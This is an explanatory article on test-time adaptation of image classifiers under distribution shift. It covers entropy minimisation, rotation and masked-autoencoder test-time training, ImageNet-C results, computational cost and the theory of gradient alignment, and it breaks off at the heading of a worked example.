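# Test-time adaptation: updating deployed classifiers without labels when the data change

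## Distribution shift and what a model can learn without labels

Test-time adaptation is a family of machine-learning methods that keep updating a trained model during use, based on the unlabelled inputs it receives. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. For example, developers might train a network to recognise cars, pedestrians and traffic signs in frames from a vehicle's camera. They train it on labelled pictures of clear daylight driving, check its accuracy on similar pictures, and install it. When the car drives into fog, the objects on the road and their correct names stay the same, but contrast falls, edges soften, and the network makes errors that it did not make in testing. Nobody labels the foggy frames, so the operator can either leave the network alone or have software adjust its weights using only those frames.

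The *source model* is the classifier as its developers trained and validated it. The *frozen model* is the source model run without updates, and it is the baseline that every adaptation method has to beat. The difference between the clear pictures and the foggy ones is a *distribution shift*.

### Which shifts show up in the inputs

*Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) sorts shifts by which part of the joint distribution p(x, y) changes between training and use, where x is an input and y is its correct label.

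Fog causes a *covariate shift*, in which the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes but the correct label for a given input, p(y | x), does not. In a *label shift*, the classes change in frequency but each class looks the same as before. For example, a medical classifier may be trained on equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients and then used in a region where the disease is common. In a *concept shift*, the inputs stay the same but their correct labels change. For example, if a hospital lowers the threshold at which a lesion counts as suspicious, identical scans now need different labels. Road-surface features that indicate "safe" in the dry and "unsafe" in the wet are a less clear example, because they fit the definition only if the water leaves no trace in the features.

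A model can learn only p(x) from unlabelled data. It can therefore detect a covariate shift in principle, but no amount of unlabelled data will reveal a pure concept shift. Label shift lies in between. Because p(x) is the sum over classes of p(y) p(x | y), a new mix of classes changes the inputs, and the classifier will more often predict whichever class has become more common. But a new scanner that makes healthy tissue look diseased would change the predictions in the same way, and the two can be hard to tell apart without labels. Almost all methods in this field assume covariate shift and a fixed list of classes. Objects of a kind absent from training are a separate problem, which Maharana and colleagues leave out of their survey.

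Unlabeled inputs can reveal a shift without showing how to correct for it. Corrales and Ríos Insua (2026), in *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation*, point out that a classifier correct over the whole input space would lose no accuracy under covariate shift. Real classifiers are accurate only near their training data, so adaptation can help, but the inputs alone do not determine where the boundary between classes should be. That requires an extra assumption, usually that every input has one clear label, so that the classes form clusters and the boundary belongs in the sparsely populated space between them. If fog moves the clusters, adaptation moves the boundary back into the gap. This can work because the starting boundary is already roughly right; they note that the same procedure would most likely give poor predictions if it started from random weights. A shift large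 enough to move much of one class across the boundary is therefore dangerous, because the update may make the model more confident in its mistakes.

*Entropy* is the standard measure of how spread out a prediction is. If the model puts probability p_c on class c, then

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c,

which is zero when all the probability lies on one class. With two classes and natural logarithms, an even split gives 0.69 and a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, found that on corrupted images predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates, and that heavier corruption brought higher entropy. These are tendencies over many images, and a single prediction can have almost no entropy and still be wrong. For an input that belongs to none of the known classes, confidence is the wrong target altogether; *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution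 Shifts* (2023) mentions a method, AUTO, that raises entropy on such inputs.

### The general update rule

Nearly every method in the field is a version of one formula:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α ∇L(xₜ; θₜ)

Here θₜ denotes the weights after t updates, with θ₀ the source model's weights, xₜ is the current batch of inputs, and α is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Each update moves the weights one step against the gradient of the loss L. Ordinary training uses the same formula with a loss that compares predictions with labels, but at test time L has to be computed from the inputs and the model alone. A designer has to decide which loss to use, which weights to change, and whether to keep the updated weights.

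One loss that needs no labels is the entropy of the model's predictions. Another option is to train the model on its most probable class as if that were the correct label, which is called a *pseudo-label*. A third is a self-supervised task, where the correct answer comes from the input itself. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) rotates each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trains the network to predict the angle. Later work uses a masked autoencoder to reconstruct hidden patches of the image. Entropy and pseudo-labels directly affect the class predictions but can reinforce wrong ones. The rotation angle is known for certain, but learning to predict it may not improve classification, and Wang and colleagues warn that too much progress on such a substitute task could interfere with the real one.

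An update can change all of a network's weights or only some of them. Wang and colleagues argue for changing a small part, because the weights are the only record of the training data that remains at test time. Their method changes the scale and shift parameters in the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. These make up less than 1% of all parameters. Sun and colleagues update the earlier layers, which the rotation task shares with classification. Other methods retrain only the last layer, or add small new modules and leave the original weights unchanged.

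Sun and colleagues tried both discarding the updated weights after each image and keeping them. Their standard version starts from the source weights for every image, takes ten gradient steps on altered copies of that image, and then predicts. Their online version takes one step per image and carries the weights forward. They tested both versions on artificially corrupted photographs, against the same network trained on both tasks and then frozen. On the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, the standard version always did better than the frozen network. The online version often did better than the frozen network by more than 10%, and was never worse by more than 0.2%. On the larger ImageNet photographs, the online version's accuracy was still rising towards the end of 50,000 images. The test conditions were favourable, however, because each run had one type of corruption throughout and the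 images came in shuffled order.

Sun and colleagues update the model on an image before classifying it. Tent predicts first by default, so a gradient step affects only the next batch. Corrales and Ríos Insua defend updating on an input before predicting its label, on the grounds that the input adds information about the current conditions and leaks no label.

They also connect this practice with *transductive learning*, an older idea in which the learner already has the test inputs and needs to label only those, rather than learn a general rule for all possible inputs. The related method of *local learning* fits a small model to the labelled training examples closest to each test input, uses it once and discards it, much as the standard version of Sun and colleagues' method discards its weights. Unlike that method, local learning needs the labelled examples when the test input arrives. The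 label-free losses were also used in training before they were used at test time. Wang and colleagues trace entropy minimisation to Grandvalet and Bengio in 2005 and pseudo-labelling to Lee in 2013. Sun and colleagues moved self-supervision to test time in 2019, Tent did the same for entropy minimisation a year later, and Maharana and colleagues date the interest in constantly changing streams from 2022.

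### Neighbouring settings

Several other lines of research deal with the same mismatch between training and use. They differ in which data the developer holds, and when.

| Setting | Data for training | What changes the model in use |
|---|---|---|
| Domain generalisation | Labelled data from several source domains | Nothing |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Labelled source data and unlabelled data from the target | Nothing |
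| Test-time training | Labelled source data, with a self-supervised task added | Unlabelled test inputs |
| Fully test-time adaptation | None beyond the finished source model | Unlabelled test inputs |
| Ordinary continual learning | Labelled data for one task after another | Labelled data for each new task |

Domain generalisation relies on training data broad enough to cover the conditions a model will meet after deployment. However, *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) observes that robustness to one shift often does not carry over to another. Unsupervised domain adaptation is easier because the developer has already collected unlabelled data from the new conditions, such as pictures taken in fog, but the resulting model is good only for those conditions.

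Sun and colleagues tested the effect of omitting that preparation by comparing their online version with a domain-adaptation method that had the entire unlabelled test set during training. Theirs had the lower error on 13 of 15 corruptions. They argue that domain adaptation must find features that suit both source and target, while a model that updates in use no longer has to suit the source. On a harder shift, domain adaptation did better. Wang and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits on photographs of house numbers, where the frozen model had an error of 71.3%. Domain adaptation with the source data reduced the error to 38.7%, while Tent raised it to 79.8%.

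In both continual learning and test-time adaptation, a model receives data from one distribution after another, but continual learning uses labels, usually several passes over the data, and often a store of old examples for rehearsal. Test-time adaptation also differs from simply using more computation at inference. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates methods that change a model's state from methods that only search or sample for longer, which typically leave no lasting change.

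### One input, one shift, or a changing stream

Resetting the model after every input stops errors from carrying over between images, but it also stops the model from building on what it learned about the fog. Keeping the updated weights throughout a single fixed shift lets that learning accumulate. Experiments with such shifts usually restore the source model before the next corruption begins, which in a real car would require knowing that the weather had changed. In *continual test-time adaptation*, the distribution keeps changing and updates carry forward, with no signal to mark each change. In the usual protocol, according to Maharana and colleagues, the 15 corruptions follow one another abruptly, with 10,000 images of each for the CIFAR datasets and 5,000 for ImageNet. Sun and colleagues had already tested a gradual shift, in which noise increased steadily through the test set. Errors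 rose for every method, but more slowly for the online one than for the frozen network. Later benchmarks use far longer streams.

Carrying weights forward introduces its own kinds of failure. *Error accumulation* occurs when wrong pseudo-labels cause updates that produce more wrong pseudo-labels. Entropy minimisation carries the same risk, as *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) notes, although it assigns no explicit labels. *Forgetting* occurs when updates reduce accuracy that the source model had. The term refers to earlier training tasks in continual learning, but here it refers to abilities that someone validated before deployment. Sun and colleagues considered forgetting harmless in their experiments, where the training distribution never came back. A car's classifier that has adapted to fog meets the training distribution again when the fog lifts, so forgetting can harm it.

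*Collapse* is the point at which the adapted model becomes less accurate than the frozen one. This happened in the digit experiment, where the adapted model had 79.8% error and the frozen model 71.3%, even without a long or changing data stream.

### The standard benchmarks

Most published numbers come from a few test sets. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 algorithmic corruptions to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Three are noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse), four are blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom), four imitate weather or daylight (snow, frost, fog, brightness), and four are digital (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression). Each corruption is applied at five severities, which gives 75 versions of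 the images. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C were made the same way from small images in 10 and 100 classes. Researchers are supposed to train on clean images and keep the corruptions for testing.

"Severity 5" is the strongest setting of each corruption, and what it amounts to depends on the dataset. YAMLE, a software library that adapts the original benchmark code, lists the settings:

| Corruption | ImageNet-sized, severity 1 → 5 | CIFAR-sized, severity 1 → 5 |
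|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise (standard deviation, pixels from 0 to 1) | 0.08 → 0.38 | 0.04 → 0.10 |
| JPEG quality setting | 25 → 7 | 80 → 40 |
| Share of contrast kept | 0.40 → 0.05 | 0.75 → 0.15 |

The strongest Gaussian noise for CIFAR-sized images falls between severities 1 and 2 for ImageNet-sized ones, though small images also have less detail to lose. Without adaptation, the network of Wang and colleagues still misclassified 40.8% of CIFAR-10-C images and 67.2% of CIFAR-100-C images at severity 5. On ImageNet-C, Sun and colleagues report results at severity 5, whereas Wang and colleagues average over all five severities, so their figures are not directly comparable.

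Synthetic corruptions leave the labels and the mix of classes unchanged, so the benchmark is a pure covariate shift by construction. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that it also lacks occlusions, translations and rotations. Two other test sets use images without algorithmic corruption. ImageNet-R, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020), has 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. A ResNet-50, a widely used network, misclassified 63.9% of them, against 7.9% of ordinary photographs of the same classes. ImageNet-A, from *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019), has 7,500 unaltered photographs, also in 200 classes, that ResNet-50 networks got wrong. A ResNet-50 therefore starts near zero accuracy by design, but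 a DenseNet-121, which was not used in the selection, also reached only about 2%. The researchers put human accuracy at roughly 90%. These photographs don't share a corruption such as fog or noise, so an adapting model can probably learn less from a batch of them.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* also gives evidence on how far results on synthetic shifts carry over to real ones. Performance on simulated blur tracked performance on 1,000 real blurry photographs. But when classifiers trained on North American shopfronts were tested on French shopfronts, error rates roughly doubled, and none of the training-time augmentations tried helped much.

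## Test-time training on a single image with a masked autoencoder

The rotation method of Sun and colleagues uses a Y-shaped network. The stem, a stack of early layers, extracts features from the image. One branch uses those features to classify the object, and the other uses them to predict the angle by which the software rotated the image. In training, the optimiser minimises the sum of the two branches' losses on the same images. At test time, only the rotation loss updates the stem, but this also changes the class prediction because the classification branch takes its input from the stem.

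### Where rotation is too easy or too hard

The benefit of this update depended heavily on the class. Sun and colleagues ran their standard version on video frames showing seven of the CIFAR-10 classes and compared it with the same jointly trained network left frozen. Accuracy rose from 15.5% to 21.6% on dogs and from 66.7% to 77.8% on ships, but stayed at 70.2% on airplanes. They found that most of the airplane frames had black margins on two sides. A network can work out the rotation angle from these margins alone, without learning anything about airplanes. For airplanes against open sky, the task was too hard, because often even a person can't tell whether such a picture is upright.

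*Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders*, the 2022 paper by Gandelsman, Sun and colleagues, argues that the problem with predicting rotation extends well beyond airplanes. In most outdoor scenes, the network can tell the angle from the horizon. In pictures taken from above, such as those of frogs and lizards, every orientation looks equally plausible, so the network can only memorise the answer.

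To test this, they ran an ordinary classifier on upright ImageNet images and on copies turned 90 degrees. They then picked the five classes where turning made the least difference, leaving out classes the classifier already handled badly. On corrupted images from those classes, test-time training with rotation reduced the number of correct predictions, while training with reconstruction increased it. Each class had only 50 images, and they chose the classes to be hard for training with rotation, so the result doesn't indicate how common the failure is.

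### Pre-training, head training and the test-time update

Their replacement for rotation comes from *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021), by He, Chen and colleagues. The software cuts a 224 × 224 pixel image into 196 square patches and hides 147 of them (75%) at random. An *encoder* turns the 49 visible patches into features. A smaller *decoder* receives those features, plus a placeholder for each hidden patch, and predicts the missing pixels. The task is solvable because neighbouring parts of a natural image tend to resemble each other, but with three quarters of the image hidden, copying nearby patches is not enough. The task also doesn't depend on the image having a clear upright direction, so it works the same way for a frog seen from above as for a street with a horizon.

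Gandelsman and colleagues keep the Y shape, with the encoder f as the stem and the decoder g and a classification head h as the branches. All three are vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The encoder is a ViT-Large.

The encoder and decoder first learn reconstruction alone, over 800 passes through the ImageNet training images, without using the labels. This gives the starting weights f₀ and g₀. The head then learns to classify from the labelled images while the encoder's weights stay fixed:

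h₀ = arg min_h (1/n) Σᵢ l_m( h(f₀(xᵢ)), yᵢ )

Here n is the number of training images, yᵢ is the label of image xᵢ, and l_m is the main-task loss, the cross-entropy between predictions and labels. The minimisation is over h only. The resulting source model is f₀ followed by h₀.

When a test image x arrives, the system trains the encoder and decoder on that one image:

f_x, g_x = arg min_{f,g} l_s( g(f(mask(x))), x )

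The self-supervised loss l_s is the mean squared error between the predicted and true pixels of the hidden patches. The system takes 20 gradient steps on this loss rather than finding a true minimum. For each step, it makes 128 copies of the image and hides a different random set of patches in each copy. The copies differ only in their masks, since the method uses no crops, flips or colour changes at this stage.

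After the last step, the system classifies the unmasked image as h₀(f_x(x)). Adaptation has changed the features but not the head. The system then discards f_x and g_x and returns to f₀ and g₀ for the next image, so the test images need not share a distribution.

### Why the encoder never learns to classify

Developers who use a masked autoencoder for classification normally *fine-tune* it, training the encoder and a new head together on the labels. Gandelsman and colleagues avoid this because fine-tuning makes the encoder specialize in recognition. Training on reconstruction at test time would then undo that specialization and damage the features the head relies on. A head trained on a fixed encoder has learned to use only features that also serve reconstruction, so it should cope better when the encoder improves at reconstruction. They say that fine-tuning works poorly with test-time training,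 but their accuracy table includes the fine-tuned model only without test-time updates, so they don't show how large the effect is.

They also tried joint training, the method used by Sun and colleagues. With a masked autoencoder, it gave lower accuracy on clean ImageNet images than training the head alone, and its accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5 averaged only 26.9% before any test-time update. They leave open whether someone could find a better recipe for joint training.

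The choice of optimiser also affected accuracy. Masked autoencoders normally train with AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. At test time AdamW first improved accuracy and then reduced it, so an operator would need labelled examples from the new conditions to know when to stop, and there are none. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum kept improving accuracy on every shift tested, even past 20 steps. In one illustration the classification loss was still falling after 500 steps.

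SGD still needs some tuning. Sun and colleagues could reuse the learning rate from the end of ordinary training, but a masked autoencoder's learning rate falls to zero by the end of pre-training. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore tried a range of rates and reported the best one for each optimiser. Their chosen rate then worked unchanged on three other datasets, which supports the choice.

Their smaller experiments used ten steps instead of 20 to save time. The averages here are over the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C at severity 5:

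- *Share of patches hidden at test time.* Hiding 50%, 75% and 90% gave average accuracies of 38.6%, 39.6% and 34.8%. At 90%, accuracy on snow fell to 27.2%, well below the frozen model's 35.9%.
- *Pixel values.* Rescaling the pixels within each hidden patch before computing the error gave 39.6%, against 36.8% for raw pixels. Part of the difference was already there before adaptation.
- *Decoder.* Updating the decoder along with the encoder, or leaving it fixed, made almost no difference.

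### Results on shifted images

Gandelsman and colleagues report their main results as accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5. "Frozen baseline" is the fixed encoder with its trained head, and the last column shows the same model's accuracy after 20 steps of test-time training on each image.

| Corruption | Frozen baseline (%) | Fine-tuned, frozen (%) | After test-time training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
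| Gaussian noise | 17.4 | 22.0 | 30.5 |
| Shot noise | 18.2 | 23.7 | 33.0 |
| Impulse noise | 18.2 | 23.9 | 32.4 |
| Defocus blur | 24.2 | 33.9 | 34.4 |
| Glass blur | 18.4 | 15.7 | 36.9 |
| Motion blur | 32.2 | 37.4 | 41.9 |
| Zoom blur | 32.2 | 37.1 | 45.9 |
| Snow | 35.9 | 37.6 | 42.8 |
| Frost | 38.4 | 38.2 | 50.7 |
| Fog | 38.6 | 36.4 | 44.7 |
| Brightness | 68.3 | 67.5 | 69.1 |
| Contrast | 6.4 | 7.8 | 9.8 |
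| Elastic distortion | 31.6 | 32.4 | 50.7 |
| Pixelation | 49.7 | 51.9 | 63.0 |
| JPEG compression | 51.2 | 51.2 | 63.0 |
| **Mean** | **32.1** | **34.4** | **43.3** |

The update raised accuracy on every corruption, by 11.2 points on average. Accuracy rose by about 19 points on both elastic distortion and glass blur, but by less than one point on brightness, where the frozen model was already fairly accurate. The updated model was also more accurate than the fine-tuned model on every corruption, though by only half a point on defocus blur.

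The adapted model did poorly on contrast, classifying only 9.8% of the images correctly. The much smaller network used by Sun and colleagues started with far higher accuracy on that corruption. On the other 14 corruptions, the new baseline was more accurate before any update than the rotation method was after its updates. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore compare gains rather than final accuracy, and their method gained more on all 15 corruptions. Because the two methods ran on very different networks, even the gains are only a rough guide to which self-supervised task is better.

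Mild corruptions reduced accuracy less, so there was less to recover. At severity 1, ten steps raised average accuracy from 72.2% to 74.3%. Ten steps slightly lowered accuracy in a few cases, such as elastic distortion at severity 2 (from 51.0% to 49.7%) and brightness at severity 5 (from 68.3% to 67.7%). By 20 steps, accuracy on brightness at severity 5 had passed that of the frozen model.

With the same settings, accuracy rose from 15.3% to 21.3% on ImageNet-A and from 31.3% to 38.9% on ImageNet-R. The method adapts to one image at a time, so it does not need the images in ImageNet-A to share a corruption.

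The fourth dataset, Portraits, contains American high-school yearbook photographs taken over more than a century, labeled by gender. Gandelsman and colleagues sorted them by year, split them into four equal parts, trained separately on each of the first three and tested on the last. Test-time training raised accuracy from 76.1% to 76.4%, from 76.5% to 76.7% and from 78.2% to 79.4%. The test part has 5,062 photographs, so the two smaller gains amount to about 15 and 10 more photographs classified correctly. The results have no error bars, and these two gains are too small to be good evidence that the method helps with slow historical change.

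### The missing augmentations

These scores were low for a network of this size, even in 2022. Kaiming He and colleagues had already reported results for a ViT-Large that they pre-trained as a masked autoencoder, fine-tuned in the usual way and ran without updating its weights at test time. Their model classified 57.1% of ImageNet-A and 59.9% of ImageNet-R correctly, compared with 21.3% and 38.9% for the method of Gandelsman and colleagues after adaptation.

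A large part of the difference probably comes from how each group trained its classifier. He and colleagues fine-tuned the whole encoder and used strong augmentations (random changes to the training images' brightness, contrast, colour, sharpness and more). Gandelsman and colleagues used only crops and horizontal flips. Stronger augmentations would have raised their scores, but they left these out because several closely resemble the corruptions in ImageNet-C, and training on them would be a little like training on the test set.

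This reason is sound if the aim is to find out how a method copes with an unforeseen shift. It applies less well to ImageNet-A, where the gap is widest, because those photographs have no added changes in brightness or contrast. It also matters little to an operator, who can use any augmentation and needs a comparison with the best frozen model they could have trained. The 2022 experiments do not show how much test-time training would add to such a model.

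Prabhudesai, Ke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Diffusion-TTA* that the gains of the masked-autoencoder method often come from the poor performance of the classifier it starts with. In their comparison, the adapted ViT-Large scored 21.3% on ImageNet-A and 39.2% on ImageNet-R, while a frozen ConvNeXt-Tiny, a much smaller network, scored 22.7% and 47.8%. But on heavy Gaussian noise the adapted model scored 27.5% and the frozen ConvNeXt 16.4%, so the weak baseline explains only part of the method's results.

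The same comparison covers images with little or no shift. The update changed accuracy from 82.1% to 82.0% on the original ImageNet test images, and from 72.5% to 72.3% on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected to mirror the original. Adapting to every image would thus take extra computing time but barely reduce accuracy in normal conditions. However, the method did not recover the accuracy that the model lost on ImageNet-V2, where the shift is subtle and natural. Sun and colleagues' rotation method did slightly better on CIFAR-10.1, a similar re-collection of the CIFAR-10 test set, reducing the error from 16.7% to 15.9%.

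*Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (2026) confirms that a fine-tuned masked autoencoder can be robust without any updates. The study hid the patches that the network attended to most. On a selection of ImageNet classes, accuracy stayed high with half of those patches hidden and was still 60.8% with 90% hidden.

### Reconstruction beyond photographs

*MATE* (Mirza, Shin and colleagues, 2022) applied the approach to point clouds, which are sets of 3D points like those a laser scanner produces. The method hides 90% of the small groups of points that make up an object, and the network reconstructs the shape. The standard version takes 20 training steps on each object and then resets the network, as with images. Training the encoder on classification and reconstruction together worked here, although it had failed for Gandelsman and colleagues.

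Their experiment also compares rotation and reconstruction more fairly, since both methods used the same backbone network. On ModelNet-40C, a benchmark of 3D objects with 15 corruptions, a frozen network trained only to classify scored 53.9%, and test-time training with rotation scored 53.0%. The jointly trained network scored 57.6% when frozen and 64.3% after test-time training on reconstruction.

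Reconstruction reduced accuracy when the corruption scattered stray points around the object, from 32.0% for the frozen, jointly trained network to 27.5%. Mirza and colleagues found that the reconstructions were also worse on this corruption than on others. On scans of real-world objects to which they added corruptions, accuracy rose only slightly, from 45.6% to 47.0%.

Other researchers have tried to make the reconstruction task fit the main task more closely. *DocTTT* (2025) applies a masked-autoencoder update to each page of handwriting before transcribing it, and uses meta-learning during training to prepare the model for that update. In *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2023), the system learns the reconstruction task itself. Niu and colleagues group such work with research that tries to make self-supervised gradients more likely to benefit the main task. For video, *Test-Time Training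 on Video Streams* (2023) runs the same masked update on each frame, and *Forget, Anticipate and Adapt* (2026) has the network predict the next frame instead of reconstructing the current one.

### What one prediction costs

Each prediction takes 20 training steps on 128 masked copies of the image, or 2,560 masked views. The encoder processes only a quarter of the patches in each view, so it handles as many patches as in 640 whole images, while a frozen model processes one image. The decoder, which works on all 196 positions in every view, and the backward pass, which computes the gradients, add further computation. Running the method on the 750,000 images of ImageNet-C at one severity takes about 1.9 billion views.

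Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that the method is slower than a frozen model and say that speed was not their focus. They chose 20 steps only to limit computation and expected more steps to bring a marginal improvement. Ten steps, with half the computation, brought the average at severity 5 to 39.6%, about two thirds of the full gain.

Adapting to one image at a time is also slow with losses other than reconstruction. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) timed several methods on ImageNet-C. Tent, which updates on whole batches, took 1,256 seconds. MEMO, which adapts to each image separately using many altered copies, took 47,344 seconds, about 38 times as long. Neither method reconstructs images, so the extra time comes from training on each image separately.

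Prabhudesai and colleagues' method is slower still. They feed the classifier's prediction to a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures of a given class. If the predicted class is right, the diffusion model should remove noise from the test image more accurately, so its error can serve as a loss for the classifier. Because the diffusion model supplies the loss, they could start from ordinary pre-trained classifiers. Adapting to single images, they raised a ConvNeXt-Tiny's accuracy from 81.9% to 83.1% on ImageNet and from 22.7% to 25.8% on ImageNet-A. But each image took roughly 55 seconds on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that rate, the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take about 32 days on one processor.

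### Faster variants

The amount of computation depends on the number of steps, the number of copies per step, the share of patches the encoder has to process, and how often the system updates. Mirza and colleagues varied all of these except the first, using the online version of their method, which takes a single step per object and keeps the updated weights. Its accuracy on ModelNet-40C was 71.3% with 48 masked copies per step, 69.7% with eight, and 66.4% with two. With one copy, accuracy dropped to 43.1%, below that of the frozen network. Hiding 95% of each object instead of 90% barely changed the accuracy, but hiding 97.5% reduced it to 56.9%.

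On a second benchmark, ShapeNet-C, updating on only every fifth object let the system process 20 objects per second on a consumer graphics card, with accuracy about three points lower than when updating on every object. These speedups depend on carrying the updated weights forward from one object to the next. Each object benefits from the updates on earlier ones with the same corruption, so eight copies and one step might not be enough for a system that resets after every input.

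*IT$^3$* (2024) describes a method that uses a different self-supervised objective and usually needs only one to three steps. In tests on three tasks, it took four to six times as long as the base model to make predictions. On ImageNet-C, processing 128 images at a time, it used 7.4 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 4.5 for the base model.

Kojima, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-TTT*, kept the reset after every image and cut almost everything else. They worked with CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. It classifies an image by comparing its features with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog". Instead of changing the encoder's existing weights, they add a small correction to them:

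h = W₀x + γBAx

Here x and h are the input and output of one layer (h is not the classification head), and W₀ is the original weight matrix, which stays fixed. A and B are thin matrices with few entries, and γ sets the strength of the correction. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves like the original. Only the last two of the encoder's 12 layers have these corrections.

For each image, the system makes 64 crops and keeps the 10% on which the model is most confident, about six. It then hides half the patches in each and takes one gradient step to make the masked crop's *class token* more like the full crop's. The class token is the vector in which the encoder summarises the whole image. The network has no decoder and reconstructs this summary instead of the pixels.

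On four shifted versions of ImageNet, the reconstruction loss alone raised CLIP's average accuracy from 57.1% to 59.0%. The confidence loss, which makes the prediction averaged over the kept crops more confident, raised it to 62.8%. Using both raised it to 62.9%, so most of the gain came from the confidence loss. On ten specialised datasets, including flowers, aircraft and satellite images, the reconstruction loss did slightly better, raising accuracy from 63.6% to 64.7%, compared with 64.5% for the confidence loss.

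The reconstruction loss had a clearer advantage in *calibration*, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On the shifted ImageNet sets, the gap between confidence and accuracy averaged 4.8 percentage points for the original CLIP, 5.6 after training on reconstruction, and 22.8 after training on confidence. An operator who relies on the model's confidence, for example to decide which cases a person should check, has reason to prefer reconstruction even where it improves accuracy less.

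Kojima and colleagues also tested pixel reconstruction in the same setting, and it reduced accuracy by 0.1 points on both groups of datasets. They conclude that high-level meaning matters more than fine detail for a model like CLIP. But their decoder started from random weights, and a single step is hardly enough to train one. The 2022 method's decoder had already learned to reconstruct images during pre-training. The result is therefore better evidence that pixel reconstruction needs a trained decoder than that it doesn't work.

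The fast version still needs tuning. Kojima and colleagues set γ to 12 for the shifted ImageNet sets and to 2 for the specialised datasets. On ordinary ImageNet images, the reconstruction loss raised accuracy by 1.1 points with γ at 2 but lowered it by about half a point with γ at 12.

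## Why reconstructing an image can improve its classification

The reconstruction loss compares predicted pixels with true pixels. It doesn't use class labels, and the update leaves the classification head unchanged. Yet 20 steps on this loss raised average accuracy on heavily corrupted images by 11 points. An encoder can get better at filling in patches in many ways, some of which would give the head worse features. The two tasks must therefore be related for the update to help as often as it does.

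### Gradients that point the same way

Sun and colleagues gave the first explanation, which applies to any self-supervised task. A gradient step on the self-supervised loss also lowers the classification loss if the gradients of the two losses with respect to the shared weights point in similar directions.

They illustrate this with a small linear network. A matrix A turns the input x into features, a main head a predicts the label y_m as a·Ax, and a second head b predicts the automatically generated label y_s as b·Ax. Write e_m and e_s for the two errors (true value minus prediction), and let both losses be half the squared error. The inner product of the gradients is then

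⟨∇l_m, ∇l_s⟩ = e_m e_s (a·b)(x·x)

The inner product of the two losses' gradients is positive if both predictions err in the same direction and the two heads weight the features similarly. Under these conditions, one step on the self-supervised loss moves the main prediction towards the true label. With learning rate η, the prediction changes by η e_s (a·b)(x·x). One value of η would remove the main error completely, but calculating it requires the label.

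Their theorem extends this to losses that are convex and *β-smooth*, which means that the gradient changes by at most β per unit of movement in the weights. Suppose that both gradients have length at most G and that their inner product exceeds some ε > 0. With a learning rate of η = ε/(βG²), one step gives

l_m(after) < l_m(before) − ηε + ½βη²G² = l_m(before) − ε²/(2βG²)

The first correction is the gain from moving in a helpful direction, and the second is the most by which curvature can reduce that gain. The bound assumes only smoothness, so it also applies to a deep network wherever the loss is smooth enough and the step is short enough.

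Sun and colleagues then measured the inner product in their rotation network on 75 test sets (15 corruptions at five severities). The average inner product over a test set correlated with the improvement in error at 0.93 for the standard version and 0.89 for the online version. These are averages over whole test sets, so they are weak evidence about single images. An operator also can't use the measurement as a check, because the classification gradient requires labels.

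In *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders*, Gandelsman and colleagues call this explanation intuitive but shallow. They argue that it replaces one unknown, the test distribution, with another, a self-supervised task whose gradients happen to be right, without giving an example of such a task. This is a fair criticism of the theorem. A small step in a direction that correlates with descent will reduce almost any smooth loss, and the theorem doesn't explain why rotation or reconstruction should supply such a direction. The measured correlation is more informative because it could have been weak.

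### A linear model of reconstruction

Gandelsman and colleagues wanted to show that reconstruction itself helps classification. They replaced the masked autoencoder with a linear one, which compresses the input into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. The best linear autoencoder is equivalent to *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. They kept only one such direction in their analysis and dropped masking, because they considered compression and masking closely related.

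They make four assumptions:

- The training inputs have a known covariance matrix Σ. Its largest eigenvalue λ₁ belongs to the direction u₁, and all the other eigenvalues equal some smaller λ.
- The label is exactly y = w u₁·x, with a known weight w. It depends on the first principal component and nothing else.
- At test time, nature draws x and y from the training distribution, but the model receives only x̃ = Rx, where R is an unknown orthogonal transformation (a rotation or reflection, which preserves lengths and angles).
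- The frozen model applies the old direction to the new input and predicts w u₁·x̃.

For test-time training, they mix the training covariance with the covariance of the single test input:

M(α) = (1 − α) Σ + α x̃x̃ᵀ

Here α is a mixing proportion between 0 and 1, not a learning rate. The adapted model takes the leading direction v₁ of M(α) and predicts ŷ = w v₁·x̃. At α = 0 it is the frozen model, and at α = 1 it does not use the training data.

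The theorem states that some α > 0 gives a strictly smaller expected error E|ŷ − y| than α = 0. The expectation is over inputs from the corrupted test distribution, with the corruption R held fixed, so the gain is an average over images. The theorem doesn't specify which α achieves it.

Gandelsman and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between bias and variance. The frozen model is biased because its direction comes entirely from data without the corruption. A direction taken from the test input alone avoids that bias but varies widely between inputs. Some mixture of the two directions should therefore perform better than the frozen model.

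### A worked example

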